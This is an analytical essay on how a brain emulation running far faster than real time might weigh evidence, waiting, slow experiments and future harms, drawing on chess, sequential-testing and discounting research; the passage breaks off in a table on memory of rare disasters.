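Let b and α both equal 1. In an easy position, where δ = 1, the player finds the better move 88 per cent of the time and takes 0.76 units of time on average. In a hard one, where δ = 0.25, she finds it 62 per cent of the time and takes 0.98 units. Her slow moves are worse because most of them come from hard positions, not because the extra thinking caused errors. If she demanded twice as much evidence in the hard position (b = 2), she would find the better move 73 per cent of the time but take nearly four times as long.

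The time left on the clock seems to offer more direct evidence. Sunde and colleagues compared moves that took equally long in positions of similar measured difficulty, and found that each extra minute left was associated with a 0.06 percentage point higher chance of playing the best move. They suggest that players with more time may feel less stress. Selection could also explain this, because a player who spends three minutes on a move with ten left probably faces a serious problem, while a player with ninety left might spend three minutes on a routine decision.

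A better test gives players more time with the same position. In an earlier study that Sunde and colleagues cite, Moxley and colleagues (2012) gave players five minutes per position. In complex positions, players at every skill level tended to improve on their first idea. Silicon Canals mentions a study of about 200 million online moves in which extra decision time improved play, and masters sometimes gained more than less experienced players.

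People also seem fairly good at knowing when to think longer. Russek and colleagues (2025) analysed 12.5 million online chess games, according to a post on the chess site Lichess. They estimated the value of further thought by comparing the moves a chess program chose after shallow and deep searches. Players thought longer in positions where the deeper search helped more. This supports the view that slow moves are often worse because players take longer over hard positions.

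### Which results apply to a sped-up emulation

The reading experiments changed how fast words arrived while the brain ran at its usual speed. In Rosser and Wright's fast version, a 60-letter statement would appear every 2.7 seconds, compared with every 14 seconds in the slow version, so the fast readers had about a fifth as much time to think about each statement. Speeding up the brain would give it more time to think about each one. An emulation at k = 1,000 watching the fast version on an ordinary screen would wait 45 subjective minutes for each statement.

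Such an emulation is therefore more like the slow readers in how it experiences outside events. The slow readers in the balloon experiment took fewer risks, and those in Rosser and Wright's experiment became gloomier. But a fast emulation would not necessarily be gloomy or careful, because it could read, work or talk to other fast minds while it waited. Its thoughts and most of its news would then arrive at a pace that felt ordinary to it, so it would resemble neither the slow readers nor the fast ones.

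*Psychological Effects of Thought Acceleration* suggests that thinking fast affects mood partly because people feel that they are thinking fast. A uniformly sped-up emulation probably would not have this feeling, because whatever process registers the pace of thought would speed up too. An emulation new to high speed might still take more risks because it was excited by how slow the world seemed, as a person might after a sudden promotion.

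Experiments on deadlines still apply to emulations that compete with others running at the same speed. When a deadline comes from the slower outside world, running faster removes the time pressure. This should reduce framing effects to the size seen in people who aren't rushed, but not to zero.

The chess results apply most directly, because a speed-up gives an emulation more steps of thought per move without changing how it thinks. At k = 1,000, two hours on a chess clock would give an emulation about 83 subjective days, or 120,000 minutes. We can't tell from human games how much its play would improve. The gain of 0.06 percentage points per extra minute couldn't continue for that long, because it would add up to 7,200 points and a probability cannot exceed 100 per cent. At some point the emulation would have found all the moves it was capable of finding, and more time would not help.

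In the drift-diffusion model, a sped-up player improves only by demanding more evidence, which means raising b. Human players seem inclined to use extra time. In the professional games, they spent about six more seconds on a move for each additional minute on the clock. An emulation of one of these players would presumably be inclined to do the same, but chess is an unusually favourable case because all the evidence is already on the board.

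### If some processes speed up more than others

An imperfect emulation might speed up some mental processes more than others, and then the risk-taking result could apply. Suppose a person's impulse to grab something turns into action after 0.5 seconds, and a doubt that would stop the hand forms after 0.4 seconds, in time to stop it. If both processes run 1,000 times faster, they take 0.5 and 0.4 milliseconds, and the doubt still forms first. But if the impulse runs 1,000 times faster and the doubt only 500 times faster, the doubt takes 0.8 milliseconds and forms too late, so the emulation would act on an impulse that the original person would have resisted.

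The effect on caution depends on how fast doubts arise relative to impulses. An emulation whose doubts sped up more than its impulses would be more hesitant than the original.

Chandler and Pronin's result would apply to the emulation only if its stream of thought ran faster than the processes that register its pace and adjust mood. Those processes would also have to respond to the mismatch as they do in people, by making the mind feel ready to act. The mismatch would need to be fairly mild, because the experimenters only doubled people's reading speed, and a mind whose parts differed in speed by a factor of a hundred might not be able to think coherently.

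Mistakes in copying could cause such mismatches. Different parts of a healthy brain seem to work on different timescales, according to a study of brain images from 960 people described in Nautilus' *Some Brains Switch Gears Better Than Others*. An emulation that got some of these timescales wrong would have the wrong balance between its processes even at k = 1. Hardware could also cause mismatches if each brain region ran quickly but signals between regions had to cross slow links between chips.

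Software can prevent the hardware problem by advancing every part of the brain by the same small step of simulated time, then waiting for the slowest part to finish before starting the next step. A slow chip then lowers k for the whole mind without changing the balance between its parts. Operators would be tempted to skip the waiting to gain speed.

The balloon game could help detect a mismatch that appeared only at high speed. Operators could have an emulation play it many times from the same starting state, at k = 1 and at k = 1,000, speeding up the game by the same factor and hiding any clue to the speed. If all the emulation's processes sped up equally, the average number of pumps should be the same at both speeds, apart from chance variation. If it pumped more at the higher speed, some of its processes had probably sped up more than others.

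## How long should a fast mind wait for slow evidence?

In the balloon test, the operators can speed up the game along with the emulation, but they cannot speed up most evidence from outside. A blood culture, for example, takes a day or more to grow, so an emulation at k = 1,000 must either act on what it already knows or wait subjective years for the result. Statisticians worked out when to stop waiting in the simplest version of this problem.

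### Wald's stopping rule

The rule came from weapons testing during the Second World War. According to a lecture co-written by Chase Coleman, the US Navy wanted to know which of two projectile designs was better, and the standard method fixed the number of test firings in advance, at perhaps 1,000. A Navy captain objected that this could waste rounds, because an experienced officer might see after a few hundred firings that one design was clearly better. The economist Milton Friedman and his colleague Allen Wallis could not turn this into a rule, so they took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald.

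Wald's solution in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) was to add up the evidence after every observation and stop once it favours one side strongly enough. The level of evidence at which a decision-maker stops is its stopping threshold. Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues explain in *Time-varying decision boundaries* (2017) that this test reaches a required accuracy with the fewest observations on average.

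Suppose an emulation has to decide whether an underground tank is leaking. A sensor sends one reading an hour, "leak" or "no leak", and each reading independently has a 70 per cent chance of being right. The two possibilities start out equally likely. Each reading multiplies the odds in favour of its answer by 7/3, so opposite readings cancel out. When one answer leads by n readings, the odds that it is right are (7/3)ⁿ to 1. For a lead of six, that is about 161 to 1, whether the lead took six or sixty readings to build up.

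The average wait comes from an old problem about gambling. Two players start with n coins each and stake one coin per round until one of them has all the coins. Norton (2022), in *The Gambler’s Ruin*, derives the chance that a given player loses everything and the average number of rounds. Here a round is a reading, and the emulation makes a mistake if the wrong side wins all the coins. For equal stakes the formulas simplify to:

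error rate e = 1 / (1 + (7/3)ⁿ)

average wait T = n(1 − 2e) / 0.4 hours

| Lead needed | Error rate | Average wait (calendar hours) | Total cost if a mistake is as bad as waiting 500 hours | Total cost if a mistake is as bad as waiting 50 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.0 | 151.0 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 15.5% | 3.4 | 81.0 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 42.9 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 25.7 | 11.0 |
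| 5 | 1.4% | 12.1 | 19.3 | 12.9 |
| 6 | 0.6% | 14.8 | 17.9 | 15.1 |
| 7 | 0.3% | 17.4 | 18.7 | 17.5 |

An emulation that requires a lead of six waits 14.8 calendar hours on average, or about 1.7 subjective years at k = 1,000, and is wrong about 0.6 per cent of the time. If it requires a lead of only three, it waits an average of 6.4 hours, or nearly nine subjective months, and is wrong about 7.3 per cent of the time.

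### Which clock measures the cost of waiting?

The best threshold depends on how bad a mistake is compared with an hour's delay. According to *Degenerate boundaries for multiple-alternative decisions*, Wald's test minimises the penalty for an error times the error rate, plus the penalty per unit of time times the average decision time. The last two columns of the table give this total in hours of waiting. If the emulation's original thought a wrong decision about the tank was as bad as waiting 500 hours, her best threshold was a lead of six, which gave a total of 17.9 hours.

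If the cost of waiting depends on calendar time, speed does not change how much evidence the emulation should wait for. The tank's owner may lose a fixed sum for every hour the tank stands idle, however fast the emulation thinks. The factor k is then not part of the calculation, and the emulation should wait for a lead of six, as its original did.

The result changes if the emulation counts its waiting time in subjective hours. At k = 10, 500 subjective hours pass in 50 calendar hours, so the last column of the table applies and the best lead is three. People outside would see the emulation act after 6.4 hours, where its original would have waited 14.8, and make nearly twelve times as many mistakes, so they would probably call it rash. But the emulation would have waited 64 subjective hours, over four times as long as its original, and might feel it had been very patient.

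Above k = 100, an emulation that counted this way would not wait for even one reading. The first reading cuts the chance of error from 50 to 30 per cent. If a mistake is as bad as 500 subjective hours of waiting, that reduction is worth 100 subjective hours, but the reading takes longer than that to arrive. To be as careful as its original at k = 1,000, the emulation would have to treat a mistake as equal to 57 subjective years of waiting.

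An emulation would presumably start with its original's sense of how long is too long, measured in subjective time. People seem to adjust their threshold for deciding, meaning how much evidence they require, when the penalty for delay changes, even if nobody tells them about the change. Kira, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2024), in *Incorporation of a cost of deliberation time in perceptual decision making*, asked four people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving and to earn as many points per minute as they could. Halfway through, the researchers secretly began cancelling some trials when a person took too long. This affected fewer than 5 per cent of trials, but all four people sped up and became slightly less accurate. On displays with no overall motion, their reaction times fell by about a third. In a model of their choices, lower thresholds accounted for nearly all of the speed-up.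 After the cancellations ended, three of the four slowed down again, though their thresholds did not quite return to their earlier levels.

Those decisions took seconds and involved only four people. An emulation could also remind itself that its boredom does no harm to the tank's owner. That might be easy for the first subjective month but harder after a year, regardless of any tendency to care less about more distant outcomes.

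A fast mind may also have a good reason to value calendar time more highly. Sandberg notes that when work speeds up, more of it could be done in each hour, so an idle hour wastes more. Malhotra and colleagues calculated the best threshold for someone who faces a long series of decisions and wants the most reward per unit of time. When readings are right 70 per cent of the time and the next case begins 150 reading-intervals after the last, the best lead to wait for is five readings. If the gap between cases consists entirely of the decision-maker's own paperwork, an emulation at k = 1,000 shortens it to 0.15 of an interval. If right answers earn a fixed reward and wrong ones carry no penalty, the emulation does best by guessing at once, because it gets through many more cases.

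This depends heavily on mistakes being harmless. If one mistake cancelled out ten right answers, the best lead would be five even if the paperwork took no time. The pressure to hurry is therefore greatest in work where single errors matter little, provided the emulation must finish one case before starting the next.

### More thought between readings

At k = 1,000, an emulation has nearly 42 subjective days to think about each hourly reading. It might use some of that time to learn how the sensor responds to temperature and correct for it, which would make each reading right 80 per cent of the time. A lead of four would then be enough for an error rate of 0.4 per cent, and the average wait would fall from 14.8 hours to 6.6.

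But thinking can only extract information that a reading already contains. If the sensor is unreliable for reasons that leave no trace in its output, the emulation can study a reading for six weeks and the reading will still be right 70 per cent of the time, so only more readings will help.

The long gaps also make it easier to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the emulation analyses one "leak" reading in six different ways, finds that each analysis points to a leak, and treats this as a lead of six. It will think it has a 0.6 per cent chance of being wrong when the true figure is 30 per cent. People make this mistake too, for example when several newspapers repeat a single source. A fast mind would have far more time between readings to produce new analyses and forget that they all rest on the same reading.

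An emulation might also give up on a good source too soon. Malhotra and colleagues show that if some sources may be pure noise, the best threshold falls as readings accumulate. Someone who has taken fifty readings without either side taking a lead probably has a useless sensor, and would do best to guess and move on. This reasoning depends on the number of readings. An emulation at k = 1,000 receives only about nine in a subjective year. After a year without a clear answer, it might well conclude that the sensor was worthless, though nine mixed readings are weak evidence of that.

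### Fast decisions and slow machinery

Sandberg expects slow information to delay fast systems more than slow computation does. He writes that "decisions cannot rationally happen faster than there is information to decide upon," and suggests that the real limit on speed may then be how much uncertainty is acceptable in the situation.

One of his examples is a nuclear missile, which takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just about long enough for the two governments to talk by telephone. Between Islamabad and Delhi it takes five minutes. An emulated adviser at k = 1,000 would have three and a half subjective days in those five minutes. It could check the radar record for signs of a false alarm and think through every available response. But the radar would have collected only five minutes of data, and a human official in the other capital could say no more in that time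 than he could to a human adviser.

Fast sensors do not solve this, because they pick up less in each reading. Machinery also adds a delay. Sandberg notes that many physical systems respond more slowly the larger they are, so small devices suit a fast controller better. If a robot arm takes half a second to close a valve, an emulation at k = 1,000 waits more than eight subjective minutes. If a ship takes five minutes to turn, the emulation waits three and a half subjective days, and if it changes its mind on the first day, it may already be too late to alter the turn.

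Where sensors and machinery are quick enough, though, speed can make action safer. An airbag's control unit decides whether to fire within 15 to 30 milliseconds of the start of a crash, by Sandberg's figures. At k = 1,000, that is 15 to 30 subjective seconds, long enough for a person to look at the readings and make a considered choice. A fast controller can also correct errors while they are small. It can open a valve slightly, watch the pressure, and close the valve again if the pressure rises too far. It can therefore safely act with less certainty than a slow controller, which may not notice trouble until the pipe has burst.

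This reason for a lower threshold has nothing to do with impatience, but it applies only to steps that the mind can take back. Sandberg points out that an early choice can remove later options, for example by using up a non-renewable resource or releasing information. People will probably know more later and may then regret the choice. An emulation that publishes a dangerous secret cannot undo the error, even if it notices a millisecond later.

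Waiting may also be dangerous. Sandberg borrows Bostrom's distinction between a state risk, which lasts as long as a situation does, and a transition risk, which comes from the change that would end it. Living with nuclear weapons is a state risk, and a radical disarmament deal might carry a transition risk. In the tank case, moving from a lead of three to a lead of six cuts the chance of error by 6.7 percentage points and adds 8.4 hours to the average wait. If each hour of delay carries a 0.01 per cent chance of a disaster as bad as the error, the extra wait adds less than 0.1 per cent to the risk of disaster and is clearly worth it. If the chance is 1 per cent an hour, the extra wait adds about 8 per cent, and the emulation should act sooner.

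More preparation reduces transition risks, and a fast mind can fit much more preparation into a day. A state risk builds up with calendar time while the mind waits for news, so thinking faster reduces it only if the mind finds a way to end the dangerous situation sooner.

### When part of a task stays slow

Amdahl's law puts a figure on how much the slow part of a job holds back the rest. Computer scientists use it to work out how much they gain by adding processors to a task that they can only partly divide up. If a fraction s of a task has to happen at the old speed and the rest runs k times faster, the whole task speeds up by:

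1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Suppose a job takes nine hours of thinking and one hour of laboratory testing. At k = 1,000, the thinking takes 32 seconds but the test still takes an hour, so the whole job is about 9.9 times faster. Raising k to 1,000,000 saves only about 32 more seconds, and no value of k can make the job ten times faster.

The human original spent a tenth of her working time waiting for the test. Her emulation spends nine subjective hours thinking and 1,000 waiting, so waiting takes up more than 99 per cent of its time on the job. This would give the emulation a strong motive to skip the test, even though the test is as informative as before.

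Checking for errors is often in the slow part. Sandberg notes that the monitoring needed to find faults in software is proportional to the average time between failures. An emulation at k = 1,000 might write a program in a calendar minute. If the program has a fault that appears about once in 1,000 hours of ordinary use, a single user would need about six weeks to find it. A thousand users might find it in an hour, but the emulation would have to release the program to them first.

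### Theory in place of experiment

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern Branwen explores slow feedback using a sealed chamber from the cartoon series *Dragon Ball Z*. Two people spend a year inside while one day passes outside, so k = 365. Nothing can go in or out until the year is over. Branwen looks for real-world uses for such a chamber and finds surprisingly few.

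The closer a subject is to the physical world, the less a researcher gains from the chamber. Medical researchers inside could not run a drug trial on patients outside, and they would have trouble bringing enough rats for experiments. They could read many papers on rat experiments, but would have difficulty combining the results, because authors often leave out figures that a reader then has to ask them for. Programmers could write a year's worth of improvements, but would still have to test them on real users afterwards. Pure mathematicians would fare better, though Branwen doubts that a year's head start is worth much to them.

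The chamber also cuts people off from criticism. Researchers constantly explain and defend their work to others, and Branwen argues that without this they easily pursue an approach that leads nowhere or make a small mistake that ruins all the work after it. People are worse at finding faults in their own ideas than in other people's. A group inside the chamber would help somewhat, but its members might all adopt the same wrong idea, with no outsider to ask why they had not tried the standard method.

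An emulation with an internet connection is in a better position, but at high speeds it would also be drawn towards theory. At k = 1,000,000, a program that an ordinary computer takes 30 seconds to build would take almost a subjective year. Text would still arrive faster than most people could read it, since a one-gigabit connection could deliver a long book in a little over two subjective hours. Such a mind would naturally turn to reading, writing and reasoning.

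The emulation's writing would get very little correction. Suppose it wrote one book per subjective year, which is one every 32 calendar seconds. If a human reader took a week to read the first book and point out a mistake, it could have written about 19,000 more by then, any or all of which might depend on the mistake. Other fast minds could comment sooner and would catch many errors of logic. But if none of them had run the experiment, they could not know that its result would contradict the theory.

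Branwen thinks emulations would be better off than people in the chamber, and suspects that sceptics about the value of speed wrongly picture a mind sealed inside it. An emulation can send a message and get an answer, even if the answer seems slow. It need not age while it waits, and it can switch to another task or, if it has nothing else to do, slow down to ordinary speed.

Switching tasks would help a lot in the tank case. An emulation at k = 1,000 that looked after 1,000 tanks would receive a reading about once per subjective hour, as its original did with one tank. That would keep it busy, so it would have little reason to settle for a lead of three. Each tank would still take 14.8 calendar hours on average, and the emulation would need good records, since 42 subjective days would pass between readings from any one tank. Switching tasks would help less with a single large project in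 which every stage depends on the result of the one before.

An emulation can avoid the long subjective wait by slowing down. If it pauses after each reading and restarts when the next one arrives, the 14.8 hours feel only as long as the time it spends thinking about the fifteen readings. It has no reason to use a lower threshold than its original did, and it doesn't spend subjective months reanalysing old data. While paused, it cannot respond to a sudden change, so it would need an alarm to wake it if the tank burst. It would also have to be willing to stop thinking while other fast minds carried on.

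## Would a fast mind care less about the outside world's future?

The tank calculation treated a wrong decision as equally bad no matter when its effects appeared. But most people give an outcome less weight the later it comes, and their discount rate measures how fast that weight falls. Hanson (1994) pointed out in *If Uploads Come First* that interest rates would seem smaller to a fast emulation, so investing in the future would attract it less "for a given set of values". Preventing a future harm is a similar investment, because it takes resources now and the benefit comes later.

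### Interest on a fast clock

Suppose a savings account pays 5 per cent a calendar year. Money in it doubles in about 14 years, which is 14,000 subjective years for an emulation at k = 1,000. The emulation earns about 0.005 per cent per subjective year. If it would rather have $100 now than $101 after a subjective year, it has no reason to leave its money there.

The same reasoning covers anything that happens in the outside world. If a mind discounts at a constant rate r per subjective year, an outcome t calendar years away is kt subjective years away, and its weight is:

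w = e^(−rkt)

If the mind instead discounts by calendar time, the weight is e^(−rt) and speed makes no difference. The table compares the two methods for r = 1 per cent and k = 1,000.

| Calendar time until the outcome | Subjective time | Weight if the mind discounts by the calendar | Weight if it discounts by its own clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1 month | 83 years | 1.00 | 0.43 |
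| 1 year | 1,000 years | 0.99 | 0.00005 |
| 10 years | 10,000 years | 0.90 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

A person who discounts the future at 1 per cent a year is fairly patient, since she gives an event ten years away 90 per cent of its full weight. If her emulation ran a thousand times faster and applied the same rate to each year it experienced, it would give that event practically no weight. Its discount rate would be 1,000 per cent per calendar year.

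People's discount rates are not usually constant, though. Kim (2010), in *Understanding Anticipatory Time Perception in Consumers’ Time-Related Decisions*, describes a study by the economist Richard Thaler in which people wanted an extra $15 to wait three months for a $15 lottery prize, but only an extra $45 to wait a year. The first answer implies a discount rate of 277 per cent a year and the second 139 per cent. Hyperbolic discounting, in which the rate falls as the delay grows, gives an outcome a weight of 1/(1 + rkt). With the same r and k as in the table, an event a calendar year away has a weight of 0.09, and one a decade away 0.01.

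Mitra and Srivastava (2024), in *Changes in time preference may simply be induced by changes in time*, simulated someone choosing between a reward of 100 now and 150 in a year. Under both discounting formulas they used, the person was less likely to wait if the year felt like eighteen months. That result follows from assuming that people discount rewards by how long a delay feels, and experiments are needed to test that assumption.

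### Does impatience follow felt time?

Everyone alive thinks at the same speed (k = 1), so ordinary choices between money now and money later cannot show whether outside time or the mind's own time matters. Researchers have instead studied how long a delay feels. Kim and Zauberman (2009) asked people to draw lines showing how long various future periods seemed, from three months to three years. The felt length of a period of t months was about 1.05 × t^0.72, so a year felt 2.7 times as long as three months, rather than four times.

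In a follow-up, people said how large a gift certificate would have to be to make up for a delay in receiving one worth $75. Their discount rates fell significantly between six of the eleven neighbouring pairs of delays when measured in calendar time, but between only two when measured in felt time. This suggests that people discount felt time at a fairly steady rate. If an emulation's felt time followed the same curve, a delay 1,000 times longer would feel only about 145 times as long, and speed would increase impatience by much less than a factor of k. But the curve comes from delays of up to three years, and an emulation at k = 1,000 would live through 1,000 subjective years in one calendar year.

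The experiments closest to speeding up a mind used sound. Many psychologists think we sense short intervals with an internal clock that gives off pulses, and fast clicks or music seem to make it run faster. Kim had 195 students judge how long delays of 10 to 60 days seemed while they listened to pulses of sound. The delays seemed about 25 per cent longer to students who heard a pulse every 0.19 seconds than to those who heard one every 1.5 seconds.

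Another 218 students listened to the Beatles' "Across the Universe" at 98 or 55 beats per minute. Those who heard the fast version perceived a 62-day delay as 23 per cent longer than the slow group did, and were more impatient. Their average discount rate implied wanting about $103 after 62 days instead of $50 today, compared with about $86 for the slow group. Most of these differences were only just statistically significant, and Kim's printed averages for the 24-day delay contradict the text, presumably because of a misprint.

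A similar experiment found no effect on impatience. In *Does time perception underlie delay discounting?*, researchers used a metronome to shift 132 students' idea of a second by about 20 per cent. The students applied the new second when estimating times of less than a minute, but their estimates of longer periods did not change, and neither did their discounting. Because the longer periods felt the same as before, the result does not refute a link between felt time and impatience, but it suggests that a faster sense of seconds need not make a month feel longer. An emulation differs because it would actually have 83 years' worth of thoughts in that month.

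In a laboratory study with financial incentives, Brocas, Carrillo and Tarrasó (2018, *How long is a minute?*) found that people who overestimated intervals of time were less willing to delay gratification. But this is a correlation, and a restless temperament could cause both the overestimates and the impatience.

How someone describes a delay to herself also matters. People discount a payment less when they read that it will come on 3 April than when they read that it will come in 80 days, even if the two are the same day. In *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting* (Bröder and Krauß, 2026), 140 people quickly chose which of two periods was shorter, one given as a date and the other as a number of days. The date seemed about 17 per cent closer than the same period in days. In a second experiment, with 80 people and some pairs of periods that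 differed more in length, the gap was about 7 per cent.

Bröder and Krauß avoided rating scales because separate groups may use the same scale differently. In a demonstration, one group rated "3 h and 50 min" as longer, on average, than another group rated two and a half days. Kim's comparisons of line lengths between groups might have a similar problem, but his comparisons of the money people asked for do not.

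If dates reduce impatience, an emulation that thinks of a harm as due in a particular calendar year may take it more seriously than one that thinks of it as 10,000 years away. An emulation with plenty of time to reflect might neglect distant harms more than a hurried one would. Ebert and Prelec (2007), in *Fragility of time*, found that time pressure made people less sensitive to the length of a delay, while a direct instruction or a visual cue made them more sensitive. When people were more sensitive, they discounted the near future less and the far future more.

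Part of impatience is a dislike of waiting. Neuroscience News' *Humans Are Impatient, Even Down to Seconds* describes two experiments in which people discounted rewards more when they had to sit through a wait after each choice than when all the waiting came at the end. An emulation that stayed awake at k = 1,000 would sit through 17 subjective hours for a reward one calendar minute away. But it would not be sitting through a wait for a harm that will happen to someone else in ten years, so its dislike of waiting need not affect how much it cares about that harm.

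### Why people discount, and on which clock

Economists often explain interest rates with the Ramsey rule, which Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) give as:

real interest rate = ρ + σg

Here ρ is the rate at which people discount time, including their risk of dying; g is economic growth; and σ measures how much people care about keeping their consumption steady. ρ combines several reasons for discounting, and they do not all depend on k in the same way.

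Pure impatience means preferring something sooner just because it is sooner. If it depends on felt time, as some of the experiments suggest, a faster mind should be more impatient, though perhaps less than in proportion to k.

An emulation's risk of not surviving depends on what might end it. Fires, wars and bankruptcies happen in calendar time. If a data centre has a 1 per cent chance of burning down in a calendar year, the risk at k = 1,000 is about 0.001 per cent per subjective year. Wear on the mind would build up in subjective time, so it would come k times sooner in calendar time. Hanson speculated that after a few hundred or a few thousand subjective years emulations might go mad or become less and less able to learn. Backups would reduce both risks. If an emulation's hardware were destroyed, its owner could restart it from the latest backup, and it would lose only what it had experienced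 since.

People also discount the future because they expect to change. *Age-Induced Acceleration of Time* (Lemoine 2015) cites evidence that people who feel more continuity with their future selves have lower discount rates and save more. People change mainly through experience, so this reason for discounting should get stronger as k increases. An emulation at k = 1,000 might feel little connection with the self it will be after a calendar decade.

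Death and personal change are reasons to care less about one's own future, such as a pension, but not about other people's. A woman who expects to die within five years has no use for money in ten, but if she poisons a well, the people who drink from it in ten years will be just as ill. Of the reasons that grow with speed, only pure impatience could make an emulation care less about other people's futures, and only if it were impatient about their lives as well as its own.

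### Interest rates in a fast economy

Interest rates seem small to a fast mind because market returns build up over calendar time. But Hanson argued that if fast emulations could increase their wealth in proportion to their speed, market interest rates would rise, and slower people would be much more tempted to save.

Hanson has since estimated, on The Jim Rutt Show, that an economy of emulations would double about every month, compared with about every 15 years today. At k = 1,000, a month is 83 subjective years, so growth per subjective year would be about 0.8 per cent, compared with 4.6 per cent a year for people now. Investing would still look less attractive to a typical emulation than it does to us, but far more attractive than the 0.005 per cent it would earn from an ordinary savings account.

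If investments grew as fast as this economy, the savings of a human at ordinary speed would grow about 4,000-fold in a calendar year. An emulation that discounted the future by 1 per cent per subjective year, from impatience alone, would then save at speeds below about k = 830 and spend at higher speeds.

She would have to trust the borrowers. In an online discussion, *Video Robin Hanson uploads economics 101*, one commenter asked how anyone would cash out the investment if the emulations decided not to honour it. Another replied, citing Hanson, that working people could already rob retired people of their savings but do not. The comparison is imperfect, because most workers expect to retire within a few decades, while a borrower at k = 1,000 would experience a thousand years before a one-year loan came due.

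High interest rates might make someone less careful about distant harms, and would not make anyone more careful. If money doubled every month, a dollar invested today could pay over $4,000 in compensation a year later. Someone who thinks money can make up for a harm would therefore spend very little to prevent it. This reasoning fails if money cannot repair the harm, as with a death, or if the investments collapse.

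Competition might also favour patient emulations. Hanson expects that emulations whose values lead them to earn the highest long-term returns could afford the most copies. A lineage that spent everything at once would own a shrinking share of the wealth. But an emulation can invest patiently for itself and still not care what happens to the town next to its factory.

### A longer life ahead

An emulation planning to live for thousands of subjective years might take the future more seriously because it expects to be there. At k = 1,000, an emulation that plans to live for 10,000 subjective years will still need electricity and a working computer in ten calendar years.

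In one of Kim's experiments, a shorter outlook made people less patient. Some of the 164 students read that life expectancy had reached 80, then marked their age on a pie chart that ended at 80. The others read that brain function starts to decline at 39, then marked their age on a chart that ended at 40. All were asked how much they would want in three months instead of a $55 gift certificate now. Those with the shorter outlook wanted $89 on average and the others $78, a difference that was also only just significant. A longer outlook might likewise make an emulation more patient.

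A long life would not make much difference unless the discount rate itself fell. At a constant 1 per cent per subjective year, the next 100 years of life have the same weight as 63 undiscounted years, and the next 10,000 have the same weight as 100. Living a hundred times longer adds less than 60 per cent to the total, because the later millennia count for almost nothing.

The discount rate might fall as the emulation ages. Lemoine shows mathematically that people who discount by felt time become more patient with age if years feel shorter as they get older. One psychological model he uses makes the felt length of a year inversely proportional to the number of years a person has lived. An emulation copied at 40 and run at k = 1,000 would have lived 1,040 years after one calendar year, so each subjective year would feel 1/26 as long as it did at the start. A calendar year would then feel about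 38 times as long as it did to the original at 40, rather than 1,000 times. Nobody knows whether the pattern would continue beyond a human lifespan, and even within one, the evidence that older people are more patient is mixed.

Many emulations might not work long enough for any of this to matter. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson said that emulations would need to retire after about a subjective century. At k = 1,000, that is just over a calendar month, so the effects of most decisions would appear long after the emulation that made them had retired.

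### Harms that appear after a decade

Suppose an emulation running at k = 1,000 is choosing a lining for a chemical tank. The cheap lining will corrode in ten calendar years, or 10,000 subjective years, and poison a town's water. If the emulation discounts everyone's welfare by 1 per cent per subjective year, it gives the harm only 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ of the weight it would give the same harm today. Even if the leak poisoned everyone on Earth, it would matter less to the emulation than one person's headache today.

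The same emulation could seem very patient from day to day. If a better measurement of the tank took ten calendar minutes, the emulation would wait about a subjective week and discount the value of the result by only 0.02 per cent. Colleagues who watched it wait for test after test might reasonably but wrongly conclude that it cared about the long run. To find out whether it did, they would have to ask it to weigh harms now against harms in a year or a decade, and check whether its answers changed with its speed.

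An emulation that discounted hyperbolically would give the poisoning a weight of 0.01, which might be enough to make it choose the better lining. But it could procrastinate. Suppose a repair next year will take 1 unit of effort and prevent 1.5 units of harm a month later. A year in advance, the emulation discounts the effort to 0.09 and the benefit to 0.13, so it plans to do the repair. When the day comes, the effort counts as 1 and the benefit as only 0.82, because the harm is still 83 subjective years away. The emulation therefore skips the repair, although its original would have done it with the same discount rate.

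If the emulation discounts other people's harms by its own subjective time, the weight it gives them depends on how fast it plans to run. If it plans to spend the next ten years switched off, it will experience no time before the leak, so it gives the poisoning full weight. If it plans to run at human speed, the weight under constant discounting is 0.90, and at k = 1,000 it is almost zero. The town suffers equally in all three cases, so an emulation that noticed this would have a good reason to discount harms to others by calendar time, or not to discount them for time at all.

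Many philosophers argue that we should not discount future harms at all, because an illness in ten years is as bad for the person who has it as the same illness today. Critics reply that if all future people counted equally, we might have to give up nearly everything for their sake. For a mind that is neutral about time, the discount rate r is zero and the weight is 1 at any speed. It could still give the leak less weight because the plant might close before the lining fails, but that chance depends on calendar time and would be the same for its human original.

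## Does a better memory make a mind more cautious?

A mind that cares as much about a leak in ten years as about one today can still be careless if it thinks a leak unlikely. Its estimate of that likelihood will depend partly on how many linings it has seen fail and how many of those failures it remembers. A longer memory would therefore often make a mind more careful about rare disasters, but a mind with a good memory can also hold on to a mistake that it would otherwise have forgotten.

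### Remembering rare disasters

People can learn about a risk from a description, such as a leaflet that gives the odds, or from experience. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) gives the example of a childhood vaccine. A parent who looks it up learns that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure afterwards. A doctor knows the same figure but may worry less, having vaccinated many children without seeing a seizure.

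The researchers gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half the students read the odds. The others saw two unmarked buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money. One problem offered a certain loss of 3 points or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The certain loss is slightly better on average. The gamble was chosen by 36 per cent of those who read the odds and 72 per cent of those who pressed the buttons.

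Much of this difference came from what the second group happened to see. They typically pressed the buttons only 15 times, and across all the problems 78 per cent of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all twelve students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, but only six of the other thirteen did. Recent results also mattered more than earlier ones. The second half of what each student saw predicted 75 per cent of final choices, while the first half predicted 59 per cent.

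A short memory can shrink a sample in the same way. If a job ends in disaster in 1 per cent of trials, a mind that recalls only its last 10 trials has a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of remembering no disaster. For a mind that recalls its last 500, the chance is 0.7 per cent.

Now suppose the job earns $1 per trial and a disaster costs $200. It loses $1 per trial on average, so a sensible mind would give it up. If each mind gives up only when the trials it recalls add up to a loss, memory makes a large difference:

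| Trials recalled | Chance of recalling no disaster | Chance of giving up the job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% |
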